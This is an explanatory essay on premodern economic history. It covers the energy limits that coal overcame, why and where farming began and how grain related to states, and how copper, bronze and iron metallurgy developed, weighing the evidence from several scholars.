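For most of history, nearly all the energy people used came from plants that had grown recently. The historian Tony Wrigley called this an organic economy. Campop (2024), a Cambridge research group on population history, explains that people got almost all their food from plants, directly or through animals. They also relied on plants for most of their fuel and raw materials. Iron production also depended on plants, because smelters burned charcoal.

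Plants need land, so a field that fed a family couldn't feed horses or sheep or grow firewood at the same time. Writing for VoxEU, Wrigley recalls Thomas More's remark that sheep were eating up men, because farmland had become pasture for wool. Better farming could raise the limit on how much the land produced, but couldn't remove it.

In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley gives a rough upper bound on the energy that plants could supply in England and Wales. The sunlight that falls there in a year carries as much energy as about 16 billion tons of coal. If plants capture 0.35 per cent of it, they store the equivalent of 56 million tons. The practical limit was much lower, since people could harvest only part of what grew and needed much of that for food. Britain's coal mines, including those in Scotland, reached an output of roughly 56 million tons a year around 1850.

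Energy Skeptic's *From wood to fossil fueled civilizations* appears to reproduce Wrigley's estimate that it would take 2 million acres of woodland to supply as much heat each year as a million tons of coal. The table applies this estimate to approximate British coal output and compares the result with Britain's land area of about 57 million acres.

| Year | Coal mined | Woodland needed | Share of Britain's land |
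|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 3 million tons | 6 million acres | 11% |
| 1800 | 15 million tons | 30 million acres | 53% |
| 1850 | 60 million tons | 120 million acres | 211% |

Even if woodland had been twice as productive as Wrigley assumed, Britain in 1850 would still have needed slightly more than its entire area. It could have imported some wood, or iron smelted with charcoal abroad, as it did in the eighteenth century. But that would have used land elsewhere, and industrialisation across Europe would have met the same limit.

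Coal avoided the problem because it holds energy that plants stored over millions of years. A mine takes up little land, and people can dig coal much faster than any forest grows. But mining uses up a stock instead of harvesting a yearly flow, so this solution can't last forever. Wrigley, in *The Path to Sustained Growth*, argues that an industrial revolution needed a source like this, since plants could not have supplied railways and large-scale iron production. This makes coal, or something like it, a threshold in the sense of a necessary condition. The woodland figures support that claim well for the scale industry had reached by 1850, but less well for the first factories, many of which ran on water power.

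Coal changed the economy slowly. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* uses Wrigley's data to show that English coal use grew by about 1.7 per cent a year between 1560 and 1800, doubling roughly every 41 years. Coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century, about a hundred years before Newcomen's engine. Before the engine, people burned coal only for heat, in houses and industry, so it could replace firewood but could not do the work of horses. Morris dates the turning point to the eighteenth century, when the British learned to turn heat from coal into motion.

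### Energy as a measure of development

The anthropologist Leslie White thought energy was the key to all human development. LibreTexts' *Cultural Evolution Revisited* gives his law that culture evolves as people harness more energy per person per year. White believed farming had greatly increased the energy people harnessed, because it gave them control over plants and animals.

Marshall Sahlins, another anthropologist, objected that energy per head was no higher after farming began, because human bodies still did most of the work. The blogger CB (2026), who quotes this objection, suggests that White's law would work better for total energy. That fits a Malthusian economy, where growth mainly raises the total rather than the amount per head. But Morris finds that energy per head rose in south-west Asia, from about 5,000 kilocalories a day around 10,000 BC to 8,000 by 5000 BC. Both could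 be right, because Sahlins was talking about mechanical work, whereas Morris also counts fuel, houses and belongings.

Morris uses energy capture as one of four measures of social development, along with organisation, information technology and the capacity for war. His estimates for the most developed regions show a long plateau before industry:

| Place and date | Energy capture, kcal per person per day |
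|---|---|
| Roman Empire, AD 100 | 31,000 |
| Song China, 1200 | Just over 30,000 |
| North-west Europe, 1700 | 32,000 |
| Yangzi delta, China, 1800 | 36,000 |
| Britain, 1800 | 38,000 |
| Western Europe and north-eastern United States, 1900 | 92,000 |
| United States, 2000 | 230,000 |

Morris sees the figures for Rome and Song China as a ceiling and links it to the limit Wrigley described, but the evidence for a ceiling at this level is weaker than it looks. Morris acknowledges that estimates for early periods involve constant guesswork. He also uses the absence of an industrial revolution in China as part of his reason for judging that Song energy capture stayed well below the European level of 1800, so the Song figure can't be independent evidence that low energy capture prevented one. In 1800 the Yangzi delta was well above the supposed ceiling, and only about 5 per cent behind Britain,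 without having industrialised.

Energy capture also doesn't reflect much of what has changed since, because a kilocalorie can do far more in a computer than in a fireplace. By Morris's figures, energy capture per person in the leading Western region rose two and a half times in the twentieth century, while his measure of war-making capacity rose fifty-fold and his measure of information technology eighty-fold. He therefore rejects an index based on energy alone.

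### Coal in Song China

The economy of Song dynasty China (960 to 1279) is a good test of whether coal is enough for industrialisation. Hartwell's *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise* compares China's economic changes between 750 and 1100 with Europe's between the Crusades and the eve of the French Revolution. Hartwell estimated from tax records that China produced 75,000 to 150,000 tons of iron in 1078. Even the lower figure is more than England and Wales produced in 1640. One later historian thought the estimate was ten times too high, but Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese metallurgy, concluded that it was roughly right.

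Coal was part of this growth. Morris reports that by 1050 it was 30 to 50 per cent cheaper than wood for heating and cooking, and that by 1075 the capital, Kaifeng, had markets that sold only coal. *Chinese blast furnaces from the 10th to the 14th century* (Wagner, 2003) gives evidence that ironworkers used coal too. Cast iron absorbs carbon from its fuel, and radiocarbon tests on three objects from the Song and the following dynasty gave ages of about 11,500 to 13,800 years. Charcoal from recently felled trees would have given much younger ages. The results suggest a mixture of about 70 per cent coal and 30 per cent charcoal.

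Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* states that coal had largely replaced charcoal in ironmaking by the end of the eleventh century. Wagner is more cautious because coal adds sulphur to iron, and even 0.1 per cent sulphur can make wrought iron almost unusable. He thinks Song smelters probably couldn't remove the sulphur, so they used coal for cast goods such as pots and coins and still needed charcoal for wrought iron. If he is right, coal eased the wood shortage but didn't end it.

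China therefore had accessible coal, a huge iron industry and strong demand for fuel, but no industrial revolution. Like the English before Newcomen, the Chinese used coal for heat and had no engine to turn that heat into motion. They also had less time than the English. The Song lost northern China, including their capital, Kaifeng, and their main ironworking region, to invaders in 1127, less than a century after coal had become cheaper than wood in Kaifeng. England took longer than that to get from coal fires to a working steam engine. But northern China still had its coal for the next seven centuries, so the invasion can't be the whole explanation.

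## Food production

Coal removed a limit that farming had raised thousands of years earlier. Farmers replace much of what a landscape naturally produces with plants and animals that people can eat, so the same land feeds far more people than it could by foraging. Why people began farming is less obvious, because the first farmers seem to have worked harder and eaten worse than foragers.

### Cultivation, domestication and farming

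Cultivation means sowing or tending plants, which may still be wild. Domestication is genetic change in a plant or animal that people breed, whether or not they intend the change. Wild wheat, for example, scatters its ripe grains, while domesticated wheat holds them until someone threshes it. Farming means getting a large share of one's food, often defined as at least half, from domesticated plants and animals.

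Thousands of years could separate the gathering, sowing and domestication of cereals. According to *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2022), people in the Near East first gathered wild cereals, and between about 9500 and 8500 BC also sowed them on a large scale, still without domesticated varieties. Rice took up to 5,000 years to domesticate in China, according to the economist Bowles (2011) in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*. Yet Bowles also cites evidence that a wild cereal can become fully domesticated in fewer than ten human generations. The delay therefore probably depended more on how people harvested and replanted than on how fast plants can change.

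The table gives approximate dates for the earliest crops in regions where farming seems to have begun independently.

| Region | Early crops | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile Crescent (Near East) | Wheat, barley | 11,500–10,500 |
| Mexico | Squash, maize | 10,000–9,000 |
| Andes | Squash, potatoes, quinoa | 10,000–7,000 |
| North China | Millet | 10,000–8,000 |
| South China | Rice | 9,000–8,000 |
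| New Guinea | Bananas, taro, yams | 7,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Sorghum, pearl millet | 5,000 |
| Eastern North America | Squash, sunflower | 5,000–4,500 |

In *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), the economist Matranga counts seven of these, leaving out New Guinea. Mayshar and colleagues use a list of 20 centres where people probably domesticated at least one plant or animal.

### Why farming began when it did

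Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that the climate of the last ice age made farming impossible. Large areas were dry, and the air held less of the carbon dioxide that plants need. The climate was also very unstable. Water temperatures off central California swung by about 8°C over centuries and millennia, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene, the warm period that began 11,600 years ago. Some warm and cold spells lasted only a decade or two. People take a long time to learn how to live on a few crops, so the climate would have changed before they had finished.

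Richerson and colleagues think that once the climate settled, farming became compulsory in the long run, because groups that got more food from their land grew and put pressure on their neighbours. Their explanation predicts that nobody farmed during the ice age and that people rarely gave farming up afterwards. Archaeologists have indeed found no ice-age farmers. Matranga objects that some places near the Equator had suitable climates for tens of thousands of years without anyone farming there. Richerson and colleagues cite evidence of sharp climate swings in the tropics too, but much of it concerns monsoons and rainfall rather than temperature.

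Matranga's own explanation is that the seasons became more extreme. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit increased the difference between summer and winter sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere, and by 12,000 years ago it was larger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Foragers who had plenty in summer and little in winter had a reason to store food, and then had to stay near their stores. Living in one place made it easier to start growing plants.

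In Matranga's model, a band can spend July on a hill and December in a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley provides γ more than the hill in December. A band that moves gets 1 + σ and then 1 − σ + γ, while a band that settles on the hill and stores food gets 1 unit in each season. Because a shortage hurts more than an equal surplus helps, settling is better if

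σ > (γ + √(γ² + 4γ)) / 2

This critical value is about 0.56 when γ = 0.2. If σ is 0.6, people who move eat 1.6 units in July and 0.6 in December. They eat 10 per cent more than settlers over the year, but settlers are better off because they avoid the hungry winter.

Matranga tested this idea by comparing simulated past climates with the dates when farming began around the world. Where the difference between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C larger, farming began about 1,500 years earlier. In any 500-year period, a place with average temperature seasonality had about a 1 in 2,600 chance of inventing farming, while the most seasonal places had about a 1 in 77 chance. These probabilities are based on only seven inventions of farming. The model implies people settled down and stored food before they farmed, but in Mexico and eastern North America they cultivated plants before they settled.

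A suitable climate was also not enough for farming to begin. Another warm period began about 130,000 years ago and lasted more than 10,000 years, with even stronger seasons in the north, but there is no sign that anyone farmed then. People may have lacked the skills or been too few. A suitable climate therefore seems to have been necessary, but it led to farming only once enough culture had accumulated.

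An older explanation for farming is that growing populations ran short of wild food. It predicts crowding or hunger shortly before farming began. Richerson and colleagues reply that populations grow too fast for this to explain when farming began. A population that starts at 1 per cent of what its land can feed and grows by 0.5 per cent a year reaches that limit in about 920 years. Foragers would have faced this pressure repeatedly during the ice age, so it can't explain why they didn't start farming until the ice age ended.

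Jared Diamond argues that farming began in certain regions because they had more species worth domesticating, and the Near East had the most large-seeded grasses. His explanation predicts where farming began better than when. When Matranga added the number of suitable species to the analysis, it helped predict the dates, but the effect of seasonality hardly changed, so both probably mattered.

Bowles and the economist Jung-Kyoo Choi stress property rights in a theory reported in WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013). A farmer works for months before harvesting any food. If custom lets everyone share whatever food is found, a family that sows a field may mostly feed its neighbours. But private property is of little use to people who live on roaming animals and scattered plants. Farming and property were each much more useful with the other, so neither could easily develop first. The theory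 predicts that farming began rarely, and mainly where people already owned houses or stores. That prediction fits the settled villages of the Near East, but the theory is hard to test because ownership rules leave little archaeological evidence.

These causes are mostly compatible. Climate can explain why nobody farmed earlier, while species, storage and property can explain why the Near East began farming about 6,000 years before eastern North America.

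### More people on the same land

Bowles estimated how much food people got for an hour's work, using data on recent foragers and on farmers with hand tools. He included the time farmers spend husking and grinding grain, and allowed for seed and for losses in storage. Farmers got 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foragers got 1,662. After he adjusted for the risk of a bad harvest and the long wait for food, the figures were 951 for farmers and 1,628 for foragers.

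This seems to contradict Kraft and colleagues, who found that small-scale farmers got about three times as much food per hour as foragers. The two studies used different societies and counted work differently, and neither could exclude metal tools. Bowles argues that most of the remaining biases in his data favour farmers. For example, modern einkorn, an early kind of wheat, is 76 per cent edible by weight at harvest, compared with 46 per cent for wild einkorn, and recent foragers mostly live on poorer land than their ancestors did. But his averages for foragers come from very few societies and vary widely, so it is safer to conclude that early farming had no clear advantage per hour than that it was 40 per cent worse.

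Foragers could still gain from farming a little. Suppose someone averages 1,662 kilocalories an hour from foraging but gets only 700 from the last hour of the day, spent picking tiny seeds. They would gain by spending that hour gardening at 1,041 kilocalories, but would lose by giving up their best hours of hunting. This reasoning explains why people planted gardens but not why they came to depend on them. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* reports on another paper that concluded that farming could emerge without being more productive than foraging.

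Farming probably spread because it fed more people per square kilometre. Suppose a valley of 100 square kilometres supports 10 foragers. If farmers clear 2 per cent of it, or 200 hectares, and each hectare yields 1.2 million kilocalories a year after seed and losses, the fields feed about 330 people at 2,000 kilocalories a day each. That is 33 times as many people, but nobody is better off. By Bowles's unadjusted figures, feeding one person takes 1.9 hours of work a day by farming, compared with 1.2 by foraging.

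The density figures are hypothetical, but they show how a way of life can spread without making anyone's life easier. Bowles suggests that farmers could raise more children because they moved less, which made small children easier to care for. Farmers also had stores and herds to defend, so they may have invested more in weapons, and their numbers would have helped them take land from foragers. Farming raised the level of population, as expected in a Malthusian economy, and Hanson also treats it as the start of a faster growth mode.

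### What the skeletons show

Early farmers were generally shorter than the foragers before them, and their bones show more joint disease and infection. Matranga attributes the loss of height mainly to eating less. But Bowles pointed out in a 2011 New Scientist article that living close to other people and to animals could also have made farmers ill. Poor health therefore doesn't show that farming produced less food per hour, so he estimated farming's output per hour separately.

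Farmers may have gone hungry less often, even if they ate less on average. When a starving child starts to eat again, rapid growth can leave a layer called a Harris line in the long bones. Foragers in the Central Ohio Valley were about 165 centimetres tall and had an average of 11 Harris lines. Their farming successors were about 3 centimetres shorter but had an average of only 4. Matranga cites seven such comparisons from around the world. The number of lines fell markedly in five, stayed about the same in one and rose slightly in one.

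This supports the idea that people gave up some food for a steadier supply. It also suggests that health began to decline before farming. The Natufians, who lived in the Near East before farming, became shorter when they settled down and stored food, although cereals were not yet their main food.

### Surplus or taxable grain?

According to a theory that goes back at least to Adam Smith, farming produced more food than farmers needed, and this surplus fed rulers, soldiers and officials. Mayshar and colleagues object that in a Malthusian economy, better farming should lead to more farmers instead of a lasting surplus. They argue that states arose where people depended on cereals, because cereals are easy to tax. Farmers harvest grain at a known time and must store it for the rest of the year, and it is slow to spoil and easy to transport. Cassava, a tropical root, is harder to tax because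 it can stay in the ground until someone needs it and rots soon after harvest.

A tax can create a food surplus where there was none. Suppose a village with *N* farmers produces 10√*N* rations a year, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Each farmer needs one ration a year. Without taxes, the population settles at 100 farmers, who produce 100 rations and eat them all. If a ruler takes a fifth of the harvest, some people starve or have fewer children until 64 farmers remain. They produce 80 rations, eat 64 and give the ruler 16.

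To test the theory, Mayshar and colleagues used data on 1,248 societies, ranked on a five-step scale from independent villages to large states. Societies that grew mainly cereals were 0.7 steps higher on average. But rulers might have made people grow grain, so the researchers also used how many more calories cereals could produce than roots in the local climate, which rulers couldn't influence. With this method, growing cereals raised a society by more than one step. The land's productivity made no significant difference once they took cereals into account.

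Mayshar and colleagues also studied what happened after 1500, when crops crossed the Atlantic. In places where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over roots, political hierarchy increased as well. This is better evidence than a comparison between regions, because it compares each country with itself over time. European colonisation happened during the same period, but the effect remained, about a third smaller, when the researchers excluded the periods in which each country was a colony. However, land productivity and the advantage of cereals are closely correlated, at nearly 0.8, so their effects are hard to separate.

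*State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) estimated which changes came first in 868 societies, using a family tree of the world's languages to account for their shared history. It found that grain probably came before states. Intensive farming, such as the use of irrigation and fertiliser, was more often a result of states than a cause of them. States adopted it at about six times the rate of other societies, while societies that had it formed states at only twice the rate of those without it.

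In Mayshar and colleagues' data, 76 of 90 states relied mainly on grain. Ten of the other 14 relied on roots or tubers, and most were small states in tropical Africa. Mayshar and colleagues claim that root-growing societies never got beyond chiefdoms, but they defend this by examining three cases coded as large states and don't address the small ones. Grain therefore made states much more likely but was not strictly necessary.

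Growing grain did not always lead to a state. At Çatalhöyük in Turkey, a dense farming village between about 7500 and 6000 BC, families stored grain in their own homes, and archaeologists have found no palace or other clear sign of a ruler. The link between grain and taxation is less certain than the link between grain and states, because Opie and Atkinson had data on taxes for only 83 societies.

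### Complex societies without farming, and farmers without states

Göbekli Tepe, in south-eastern Turkey, shows that people could organise large projects before they had domesticated crops or livestock. From about 9500 BC they put up carved limestone pillars as tall as 5.5 metres and weighing several tons. Excavators found the remains of wild animals and wild cereals, but no domesticated ones. Klaus Schmidt, who led the excavation, suggested that the need to feed the builders encouraged people to start farming. The site also contains thousands of grinding tools, so wild grain may already have made it easier to feed such gatherings. Nothing found there points to a state, and the builders may not have had permanent rulers.

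On the Northwest Coast of North America, people lived in large wooden houses and had hereditary nobles and slaves, but got most of their food from fishing and gathering. They dried salmon during its short season and ate it through the winter. Mayshar and colleagues cite research on Californian foragers who also began storing salmon, at about the time they moved into permanent villages and their societies became more complex. Salmon takes a lot of work to catch and dry, but dried salmon takes little work to eat, so a store of it is worth stealing and guarding. These cases suggest that inequality depends more on storable food than on farming. But none of these societies became a state, so going from nobles to a state must have required something more.

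New Guinea is the opposite case, with farming but no states. People there have grown bananas, taro and yams for about 7,000 years. In the seventeenth century they adopted the sweet potato, which greatly increased their food supply and population. They held larger feasts and slaughtered more pigs, but the highlands remained divided among small warring groups. This suggests that a food surplus alone is not enough to produce a state.

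Two neighbouring peoples in the Congo differed in both farming and government. The Bushong took up maize in the seventeenth century and became a kingdom, while the Lele across the river avoided cereals and had no king. Maize may have helped create the kingdom, but a Bushong leader promoted the crop, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the case to argue that political change came first. One pair of societies isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

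### One sequence or many?

The political scientist Scott argues in *Against the Grain* that the earliest large permanent settlements grew up in wetlands and lived mostly on wetland resources rather than grain. People could therefore settle down without irrigation or a government. This is a good objection to the first half of the traditional story, in which people began to farm, settled in villages, dug irrigation canals and then formed states to manage the canals. It doesn't contradict Mayshar and colleagues, since Scott also thinks that states needed grain they could tax. He argues that some hill peoples in South-East Asia grew root crops partly to escape the states in the valleys. If so, politics can affect which crops people grow, as well as the reverse.

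In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the idea of fixed stages. They argue that people often experimented with farming and hierarchy and then abandoned them. In Britain, for example, people largely stopped growing cereals around 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts, although they kept their cattle and pigs. This counts against the claim that farming always advanced once it began. Richerson and colleagues can reply that they were describing the long run, and that cereal farming later returned to Britain.

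Some regularities are also hard to explain with a theory of free experiment. *The Origins of States*, an essay that compares the regions where states first formed, finds that public works such as grain stores, irrigation or roads came before the state in every region, and that trade did in all but two. Other steps varied more. In Egypt and on the Kachi Plain in Pakistan, signs of conflict between groups appear only after states had formed, so war can't have been a necessary first step there.

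According to *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022), most people did not live under a centralised government until the seventeenth century at the earliest, about 5,000 years after the first states formed in Mesopotamia.

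## Metallurgy

Metalworking and cities did not always develop together. Villagers in Serbia smelted copper for centuries without building cities, and people in Mexico built some of the largest cities of their time with stone tools. Metal still looks like the natural next step after farming, because a ruler who can collect grain can feed people who don't farm, such as miners and smiths, and because archaeologists have named whole ages after bronze and iron.

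### From hammering to smelting

Copper sometimes occurs in the ground as metal, and people can shape this native copper with a stone hammer. Hammering hardens it, and too much makes it crack. A smith can prevent this by annealing the copper, which means heating it to a few hundred degrees Celsius to soften it. A campfire is hot enough for this. *On the origins of extractive metallurgy* (Radivojević, Rehren and colleagues, 2010) reports signs of annealing at Çayönü in eastern Turkey shortly before 8000 BC. People already heated flint to improve it, so annealing took little new knowledge.

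To cast copper, people had to melt it at 1,084 °C, which is hotter than most campfires and most early pottery kilns. People could learn to control fire and air by using kilns, but to melt copper they also had to burn charcoal and blow air into it through pipes.

Melting only turns solid metal into liquid metal, whereas smelting turns ore, which is rock, into metal through a chemical reaction. Malachite, a green copper ore, breaks down into copper oxide when heated. Charcoal that burns with too little air gives off carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen:

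CuO + CO → Cu + CO₂

Charcoal gives off large amounts of carbon monoxide only above about 800 °C. Smelters had to keep oxygen scarce while still blowing in enough air to keep the fire hot. At about 1,100 °C, the copper and much of the waste rock melt, and the rock forms a glassy slag that separates from the metal.

| Step | Approximate temperature | What people needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Hammering native copper | Room temperature | A deposit of native copper |
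| Annealing | A few hundred °C | An open fire |
| Melting and casting copper | Above 1,084 °C | Charcoal, blowpipes, a heat-resistant container |
| Smelting copper ore | 1,100–1,200 °C | Knowledge of ores, control of the air supply |
| Casting bronze with 10% tin | 1,000–1,100 °C | Tin, often from far away |
| Smelting iron | 1,100–1,300 °C | Much more charcoal, a furnace, a smith to hammer the result |

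The table lists the steps from easiest to most difficult, but people didn't necessarily learn them in that order. *A Chalcolithic Error* (Thornton, Golden and colleagues, 2010) points out that there is no evidence that anyone melted native copper before smelting began. A copper macehead from Can Hasan in Turkey, which archaeologists long believed was cast in the sixth millennium BC, turned out to have been hammered. Earlier melting would be hard to detect, because native copper that has been melted and cast looks the same as smelted copper under a microscope. People may well have learned to melt and smelt copper at about the same time.

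One step in metallurgy did not inevitably lead to the next. People around the Great Lakes of North America hammered and annealed native copper for thousands of years but never smelted ore.

### Copper at Belovode

Radivojević and colleagues found small pieces of copper slag at Belovode, a large farming settlement in eastern Serbia, in layers dating from about 5000 to 4650 BC. The slag contained manganese, zinc and cobalt, which come from ore, so the villagers must have been smelting ore rather than remelting copper. *The Rise of Metallurgy in Eurasia*, a later study of the site by Radivojević and others, confirmed the early date and placed the secure evidence of smelting in the 49th century BC.

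The smelters evidently knew their ores. They made beads from malachite from one source but smelted a darker, manganese-rich ore from another. Manganese made smelting easier because the slag stayed liquid even when the mixture of gases in the fire varied. Archaeologists found no furnaces or crucibles, so the smelters may have used a hole in the ground and blowpipes. They apparently worked in a separate part of the settlement from the people who cast the copper. This suggests some specialisation, but nobody knows whether anyone smelted all year round.

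Copper tools became common in the Balkans. Archaeologists know of about 4,300 from this period, weighing 4.7 tonnes in all, compared with fewer than 300 cast copper objects from the entire Near East. The industry was still small. Even if people made a hundred times as much copper as survives, all within 500 years, they would have produced only about a tonne a year across the region. Most villagers must have continued to do most of their work with stone, bone and wood.

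### One origin or several?

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe believed that people in the Near East invented smelting and that everyone else learned it from them. In 1969 Colin Renfrew argued instead for several independent inventions, including one in the Balkans. The slag from Belovode supports Renfrew, since it is more than 500 years older than the earliest secure evidence of smelting in the Near East. Yet Pernicka, who helped publish that slag, reports in *Development of metallurgy in Eurasia* that most scholars still tend to favour a single invention.

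Supporters of a single origin need evidence of earlier smelting in the Near East, but their evidence has been weak. For over 40 years, many relied on apparent slag, about 8,500 years old, from Çatalhöyük in Turkey. IBTimes UK's *Mysterious origins of metal-making solved by analysis of 8,500-year-old copper* describes a reanalysis that found the material was green pigment in a grave that had burned by accident.

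*Early copper production by the last hunter-gatherers* (Muşkara, Bozbaş and colleagues, 2025) argues that people at Gre Fılla, in the upper Tigris valley, produced copper before farming. The evidence includes a glassy lump containing small copper droplets, which The Jerusalem Post dates to about 11,000 years ago. If the paper is right, people smelted copper some 4,000 years before Belovode and before they made pottery. But an accidental fire can easily mislead archaeologists, as one did at Çatalhöyük, and no continuous craft seems to connect Gre Fılla with later smelting. Even if the lump is smelting slag, the skill may have died out, as difficult skills often do in small populations.

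Metal objects can also spread long before the skills to make them. *The Beginning of Metallurgy in the Southern Levant* (Garfinkel, Klimscha and colleagues, 2014) describes a copper awl from a grave in the Jordan Valley that dates to the late sixth millennium BC. Its composition suggests that it came from far away, probably the Caucasus. Local people began to make metal only centuries later. People could learn from an awl that copper is useful, but not which rock to heat or how to keep the air out. Smelting therefore probably spread mainly through people who taught it. It could have spread this way from a single origin, but objects alone can't show that it did. *The earliest lead ore processing in Europe* concludes that nobody can identify one region as the origin of copper casting.

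The evidence from the Americas is clearer. People near Lake Titicaca were hammering gold about 4,000 years ago, and Andean metalworkers later learned to smelt copper without any known contact with Eurasia. Thornton and colleagues cite more than 100 furnaces at Batán Grande in northern Peru. People therefore invented smelting at least twice, whether or not it was invented independently in the Balkans.

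### Tin from distant mines

Bronze is usually about nine parts copper to one part tin. It is harder than copper, melts at a lower temperature and is easier to cast. But tin is more than 30 times rarer than copper in the Earth's crust, and most deposits were far from the early cities, so those cities usually had to trade to get bronze.

Around 1320 BC a ship sank off Uluburun, on the south coast of Turkey, with 10 tonnes of copper and 1 tonne of tin. *Tin from Uluburun shipwreck shows small-scale commodity exchange fueled continental tin supply* (Powell, Frachetti and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this was enough to make bronze swords for almost 5,000 soldiers. The copper came from Cyprus. To trace the tin, Powell and colleagues measured trace elements and isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) in 105 ingots. They attribute 68 to the Taurus Mountains of Turkey and 35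 to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, over 3,000 kilometres away. They couldn't trace the other two with confidence.

Powell and colleagues acknowledge that the chemistry of most of the 35 distant ingots overlaps with that of tin from Cornwall, in south-west England. They prefer Central Asia because some of these ingots contain unusually large amounts of tellurium, which is typical of shallow deposits like those in Tajikistan, and because ingots of this shape are unknown in Britain. *Why Central Asia's Mushiston is not a source* (Berger, Kaniuth and colleagues, 2023) rejects this conclusion. It argues that the ingots are similar to others from Britain and Israel, and that south-west England is a very likely source for part of the cargo. Lead from elsewhere has contaminated many of the ingots, which makes their lead isotopes hard to interpret.

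On either view, some of the tin had travelled about 3,000 kilometres. The trade didn't depend on large states at both ends, since the miners in Tajikistan were probably seasonal herders and south-west England had no cities.

### Iron without melting

Iron ore is common, so ironworkers could usually do without distant suppliers. But pure iron melts at 1,538 °C, far beyond what early furnaces could reach. They could still smelt it, because carbon monoxide removes oxygen from iron oxide well below that temperature:

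Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

The ore turns into iron without melting. The waste rock melts at about 1,200 °C and much of it drains away as slag, leaving a bloom, a spongy lump of iron with slag trapped inside. A smith then reheats the bloom and hammers it to squeeze out the slag and press the iron together. Iron that absorbs about 4 per cent carbon melts near 1,150 °C, so Chinese ironworkers could cast it.

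The main difficulty in smelting iron was keeping enough carbon monoxide in the furnace. Copper oxide loses its oxygen even with only a little carbon monoxide. At 1,000 °C, iron ore loses the last of its oxygen only if carbon monoxide makes up at least roughly 70 per cent of the mixture of carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide. The reaction needs about 0.3 kilograms of carbon for each kilogram of iron, but early furnaces burned many times as much to stay hot.

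Copper smelters may have discovered iron smelting by experimenting with iron-rich rocks. In the 1950s archaeologists found piles of hematite, an iron oxide, in a 3,000-year-old workshop at Kvemo Bolnisi in Georgia, and concluded that people had smelted iron there. In 2025 Nathaniel Erb-Satullo and a colleague reanalysed the remains. According to Cranfield University's *How a 3000 year old copper smelting site could be key*, the workers were instead smelting copper and added the hematite as a flux, which increased the amount of copper they recovered.

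The workers at Kvemo Bolnisi therefore recognised iron oxide as a separate material and deliberately put it in a furnace. *Direct evidence for the co-manufacturing of early iron and copper-alloy artifacts* (Erb-Satullo, Jachvliani and colleagues, 2020) also reports that early metalworkers in the Caucasus made iron and copper-alloy objects together. These findings make it plausible that copper smelters invented iron smelting, but they don't prove it. Kvemo Bolnisi is only one site, as ScienceAlert notes, and people elsewhere were probably already smelting iron by then.

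Copper smelters in northern Peru also used iron oxide as a flux, but nobody in the Andes went on to smelt iron, so experience with this flux was not enough to lead to iron smelting. It may not have been necessary either, because people in much of sub-Saharan Africa adopted iron without a bronze age, mostly during the first millennium BC. If they invented iron smelting themselves, it didn't require a long tradition of copper smelting. But they may have learned it from North Africa or the Nile valley, in which case copper smelters could still have invented it. The dates are too uncertain to show which happened.

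### Cities with stone tools

Cities can develop without metal tools. Teotihuacan, in ancient Mexico, had perhaps 100,000 inhabitants by AD 400, before metalworking reached the region. Its people cut with blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass that takes a sharper edge than bronze. The Maya used stone tools to build stone temples, and developed a full writing system. The Aztecs had some copper axes and chisels but still relied heavily on obsidian, even in their capital, Tenochtitlan, which had well over 100,000 inhabitants in 1519.

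Andean societies had metal but long valued it mainly for its appearance. The archaeologist Heather Lechtman showed that their metalworkers cared a great deal about colour. They mixed gold with copper and then removed the copper from the surface, so that the object looked like solid gold. The Incas later spread bronze tools through their empire, but their masons shaped the famous stone walls largely with hammerstones.

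Cities, states and writing therefore did not require metal tools. There is also little sign that metal tools led to a lasting rise in the growth rate. Hanson's estimates of world output fit a single growth mode from early farming to industry, with no separate mode for bronze or iron, although the data are too sparse to rule out a small change.

### What metal did and what it reveals

Metal could still change societies where people had a use for it. Early ploughs were wooden, and iron ploughshares later helped farmers break heavier soils. But a ploughshare is useful only with an animal to pull it, and the Aztecs and Incas had no such animals. Bronze and iron also made better swords and armour, and statistical comparisons of past societies link iron weapons with larger states.

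The case that metal was necessary is strongest for industry. A steam engine needs a large, airtight cylinder that withstands heat, and nobody could make one from wood or stone. Newcomen's first engines had brass cylinders, which were soon replaced by cheaper cast iron ones. But metal was not sufficient, since Song China produced enormous amounts of iron without industrialising.

In many other cases, metal may be more a sign of development than a cause. The Uluburun cargo is evidence of merchants, sailors, miners and a reliable system of exchange. Demand for bronze probably strengthened these networks, as Powell and colleagues argue, but people can have such networks without metal. Specialist Maya toolmakers at Colha, in Belize, made stone axes in huge numbers and supplied other settlements, and an archaeologist who looked only for metal would miss them.

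### The Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages

The Danish antiquarian Christian Jürgensen Thomsen developed the three-age scheme between 1816 and 1825 to arrange a museum collection by date. He worked out the order partly from which objects people had buried together. The scheme is useful for dating finds in Denmark but much less useful as a general account of development. *Lead isotopes of prehistoric copper tools define metallurgical phases* notes that it applies mostly to Europe and the Near East, and that even there the timing and manner of adoption varied from place to place.

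A society's main metal can be a poor guide to the rest of its development. Britain had switched completely from copper to tin bronze by about 2100 BC, when it had no towns or writing. Egypt completed the same switch only between about 1500 and 1300 BC, roughly a thousand years after it built the great pyramids. Techniques also didn't replace one another in a neat order. Thornton and colleagues report that for more than 500 years, people at Tepe Hissar in Iran smelted copper both in small crucibles in one neighbourhood and in furnaces 100 metres away.

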